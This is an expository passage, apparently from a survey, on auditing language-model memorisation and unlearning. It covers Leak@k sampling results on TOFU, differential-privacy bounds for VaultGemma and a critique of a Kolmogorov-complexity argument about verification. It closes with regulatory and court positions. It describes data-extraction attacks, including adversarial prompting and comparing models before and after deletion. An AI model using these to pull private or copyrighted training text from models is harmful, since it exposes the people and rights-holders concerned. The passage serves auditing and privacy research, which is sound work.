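Many tests also use greedy decoding, which gives each question only one chance to expose the deleted text. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) instead samples 200 answers to each question and estimates the chance that at least one of k answers would reveal the deleted information. The table gives its results for a small Llama model on the TOFU questions about invented authors. NPO, BLUR-NPO and RULE are unlearning methods, and RULE is the researchers' own. The last row shows a model retrained without the invented authors that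 the other models were meant to unlearn.

| Model | Correct in 1 sample | Correct at least once in 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |

The retrained model never saw the deleted answers, but it still gave a correct one at least once for 62.2% of the questions. It must have guessed them or worked them out from the question. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is therefore too strong. In another of their tests, a model retrained without the relevant news article was asked which bus number would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. It gave the right number, 669, within 64 samples.

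So NPO's 74.5% is evidence of remaining information only to the extent that it exceeds 62.2%, and BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model did. RULE's very low scores raise a different concern. A model that had never learned the answers would sometimes guess right, so one that almost never does may be using information it has retained to avoid them. If a question has only two possible answers, an auditor can work out the right one from a model that always avoids it.

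Leak rates also differ widely between questions, which the averages don't show. If NPO's model had a 20.6% chance of leaking on every question, almost every answer would have appeared within 128 samples, but about a quarter did not. The model may have lost those answers or may just produce them rarely. By the calculation above, a question with no leak in 200 samples could still have a leak rate of up to 1.5%.

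Leakage also depended on the sampling settings. Top-p, a common setting, limits each choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Taking more samples of the TOFU answers hardly increased leakage when p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but did increase it when p was 1, even at a low temperature. Two auditors who made the same number of attempts on the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they used different settings.

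Changing the prompts can matter even more. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 on a standard measure of forgetting, but that 72.8% to 84.3% of responses to adversarial prompts still leaked the targeted information. The rate for a model with no unlearning was 87.5%. To interpret these figures, we would also need the rate for a model that had never been trained on the information. The retrained model's results suggest that this rate could be high.

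A failed extraction after unlearning is more informative if the auditor also runs the same search on a retrained model. Even then, it supports only the claim that the auditor can't tell the two models apart using this search.

### A guarantee from private training

Differential privacy requires no search, because its guarantee comes from how the developer trained the model. At each step, ordinary training calculates how every example would change the weights and adds up the changes. Private training first shrinks any example's change if it is larger than a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total. The size limit keeps any single example from moving the weights far, and the noise hides most of its effect.

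The usual guarantee keeps the limit of e^ε on how much one record can multiply the probability of an outcome, but adds a small allowance, δ, for cases where that limit fails. For any set of possible outcomes S,

Pr[outcome in S, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[outcome in S, without it] + δ.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights released in 2025, from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, including a single sequence in the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times more likely.

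Suppose one training sequence contains a random password that nothing else in the data depends on. By the no-hypercompression inequality, a model trained without that sequence has at most a 2⁻ᶜ chance of saving c bits on the password. For VaultGemma trained with the sequence, the chance is at most 7.4 × 2⁻ᶜ + δ.

| Bits saved on the password | Chance without the sequence | Chance for VaultGemma |
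|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | at most 1 in 1,000 | at most 7 in 1,000 |
| At least 20 | at most 1 in a million | at most 7 in a million |
| At least 30 | at most 1 in a billion | at most 7 in a billion |
| At least 40 | at most 1 in a trillion | at most 1.2 in 10 billion |

In the last row, nearly all of the bound comes from δ, so larger savings would hardly lower it. This kind of bound is the closest thing we have to a certificate that a model hasn't memorised a text. It covers every prompt and every extraction method, including ones nobody has invented yet, because the inequality applies to the weights and to anything computed from them.

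The guarantee also applies to ordinary prose, even if no one knows how many bits the prose needs. If a model trained without a paragraph would have a one in a million chance of encoding it in under 50 bits, then training on the paragraph once raises that chance to about 7 in a million at most. But we can't use the guarantee to work out what the chance would be without the paragraph. If the rest of the data makes the paragraph easy to predict, a private model can predict it too.

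The guarantee weakens quickly when a text appears in several sequences. For k sequences, ε becomes kε and δ grows roughly as fast as e^(kε). With ten copies of the password, the bound on the probability of saving 40 bits rises from about 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 110. With 13 copies, the standard formula gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Famous quotations appear far more than 13 times. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, so the guarantee covers separate passages but not the whole novel.

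A weak guarantee doesn't mean that the model memorised the text. Google prompted VaultGemma with 50-token openings from its training data and detected no memorised continuations. This is the weaker kind of evidence discussed above, because it depends on the prompts, but it suggests that the noise gives more protection than the formula guarantees.

With an ε of 2, someone who starts out 50% sure that a sequence was in the training data could still end up as much as 88% sure, ignoring δ. The privacy guarantee also made VaultGemma less capable. Google found it about as capable as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

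The privacy guarantee can't be verified from the weights alone, because it is a property of the training procedure and a non-private run could in principle produce the same weights. An outsider therefore has to trust the developer's account of the training or inspect the code and records. Canary tests can reveal a faulty procedure, but passing them doesn't prove that the procedure is sound.

Some unlearning methods offer a similar guarantee, which limits how far the resulting model can differ from one retrained without the deleted data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes an audit that can reject such a claim by showing that the true ε is larger than the stated one. These guarantees must hold for the deletion of any group of records, so they are closer to the k-sequence version of differential privacy than to the single-record version.

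### Leaving the text out

The simplest guarantee would be never to train on the text, since a model can't memorise a text from a copy it never saw. If the developer publishes the training data, anyone can search it for copies. But near-copies can remain, as they did when Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies and retrained.

A claim that a text was excluded from the training data has to specify how different a passage must be before it no longer counts as a copy. Cooper and colleagues choose a passage length and a maximum distance, such as a number of edits, and count a text as absent only if no training passage of that length falls within that distance. This condition is stricter than holding out the text itself, and a computer can check it. But it misses translations and facts reworded on other pages, so a model could still learn a person's address from a page that passes the check.

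Excluding a text from training can even expose it if people can compare the model with an earlier version. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) examines exact unlearning, which produces the same model as retraining without the text. In one test, on what appears to be its strictest measure, extraction recovered 0.4% of the deleted texts from the new model alone, 10.1% from the old model alone, and 22.4% when the attack used both.

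An attacker who can compare the model before and after the deletion can look for continuations that became much less likely, which are good candidates for the deleted text. A certificate that the new model contains nothing about the text could be correct and still not cover what someone can learn from having both versions. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because a developer can't recall copies of the old version.

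### Does Chaitin's theorem rule out verification?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that more computing power can't remove. If he is right, many audits that look straightforward are impossible in principle.

The string x encodes a single interaction with an AI system, including the input, the output and a policy that the output should follow. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. A verifier is a sound formal theory together with a program that checks its proofs. The theorem is that each such theory proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is sufficiently large.

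The proof is the same as Chaitin's, except that the program searches for proofs of statements in this form.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on compliance. A sound theory can't prove K(x) > n for large n, so it can't prove K(x) > n together with any other claim. Hasan's corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances whose complexity exceeds any fixed bound doesn't follow from the theorem. Certifying compliance requires only a proof of P(x), not a proof that x is complex.

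A simple policy, under which a string x complies if its length is even, shows the mistake. Hasan assumes that compliant strings are plentiful, meaning that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the m-bit strings comply. This policy meets the assumption with d = 0, since every string of even length complies.

No standard theory can prove that a record of a million coin flips has complexity anywhere near a million bits. But any theory with basic arithmetic can prove that the record has even length, by counting the bits. It can do the same for every other string of even length, so a single verifier certifies all the compliant instances and the corollary is false.

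The same reasoning covers any policy that a program can check. If a program can use the planned speed and the distance to an obstacle to work out whether a car will stop in time, the record of its calculation is a proof of compliance, however complex the rest of the scene is. The halting problem does impose limits for policies that no program can decide, such as a requirement that a piece of software never prints a password on any input. These limits can affect even short, simple programs.

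Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. The proposal is reasonable, and it works because his corollary is false. The two conflict because he defines verification as the existence of a proof that the checker accepts, so an instance that the verifier can't certify has no such proof to attach.

A program can easily check that an output contains no 50-token passage from a given novel. Chaitin's theorem is an obstacle only when an auditor claims that a text has no short description, and regulators and courts are unlikely to need that claim.

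### What regulators and courts ask for

European data protection law comes closest to requiring an audit that shows data has not been memorised. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Under this opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model itself and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators have to decide case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

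This standard doesn't require proof that extraction is impossible. A differential privacy guarantee is relevant evidence, and so is a bound on the extraction rate, especially if the auditor tested strong attacks. The Board doesn't say what rate counts as insignificant. A rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for a poem but not for a patient's diagnosis, and a popular service could receive 3,000 similar requests in an hour. The Opinion also puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a regulator that can't confirm anonymity from the documentation may find that the developer has failed in its duty to show compliance.

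In November 2025, two courts reached different answers on whether an AI model can itself be a copy of a copyrighted work. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, a Munich court held that memorised song lyrics in OpenAI's model were copies under EU law. The lyrics had also appeared in ChatGPT's outputs. In *Getty v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

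Lemley and Cooper note that the English court evaluated a different kind of model on different evidence, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict about what memorisation is. According to the English judgment, the weights don't directly store the pixels of billions of images, and a single image has only a limited effect on them. This describes a typical image well, but the model may still have memorised a particular one. Both rulings are from courts of first instance, and Lemley and Cooper describe the Munich decision as under appeal in 2026.

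American courts had not decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. They predict that judges will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if people can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley had no AI developers as clients by July 2026, but he has represented them in several of the copyright cases he and Cooper discuss. Even so, the two conclude that some models do contain copies.

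Their clearest example of memorisation is the first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B. At the other extreme, thousands of attempts fail to extract any significant part of *Sandman Slim*, so they see no copy in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as can be detected with current methods.

They explain why ease of extraction matters by pointing out that Microsoft Word can also produce *Hamlet*, but only if the user types in the whole play. The adversarial compression ratio is based on a similar idea.

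Works that appear about once in a thousand attempts are harder to classify. Lemley and Cooper lean towards saying that the model contains no copy of them, because it generates them on the spot along with hundreds of other outputs. But they also note that the memorised passage might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each alternative has one of 1 in 100 million (code lengths of 10 and 27 bits). A method that looks for the most probable continuation could then return the memorised passage every time, so whether the model contains a copy would depend on which method the court had in mind.

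A functional test would make an auditor's work easier, because sampling can support a claim about effort. If 3,000 attempts with a reasonable prompt fail to produce the passage, producing it probably takes more than a thousand attempts on average with that prompt. But the legal answer could change if someone finds a better prompt or search method, even if the weights stay the same. Lemley and Cooper accept this and expect later methods to extract more. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on some books can make it reproduce others from its original training.

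If a court finds a copy, the developer may have to remove it or destroy the model, and plaintiffs have already asked for destruction in several cases. Lemley and Cooper think complete removal from an existing model is very difficult and perhaps impossible. A court that ordered removal would have to decide what evidence to accept, since a failed attempt to extract the text would not be enough to show that it was gone.
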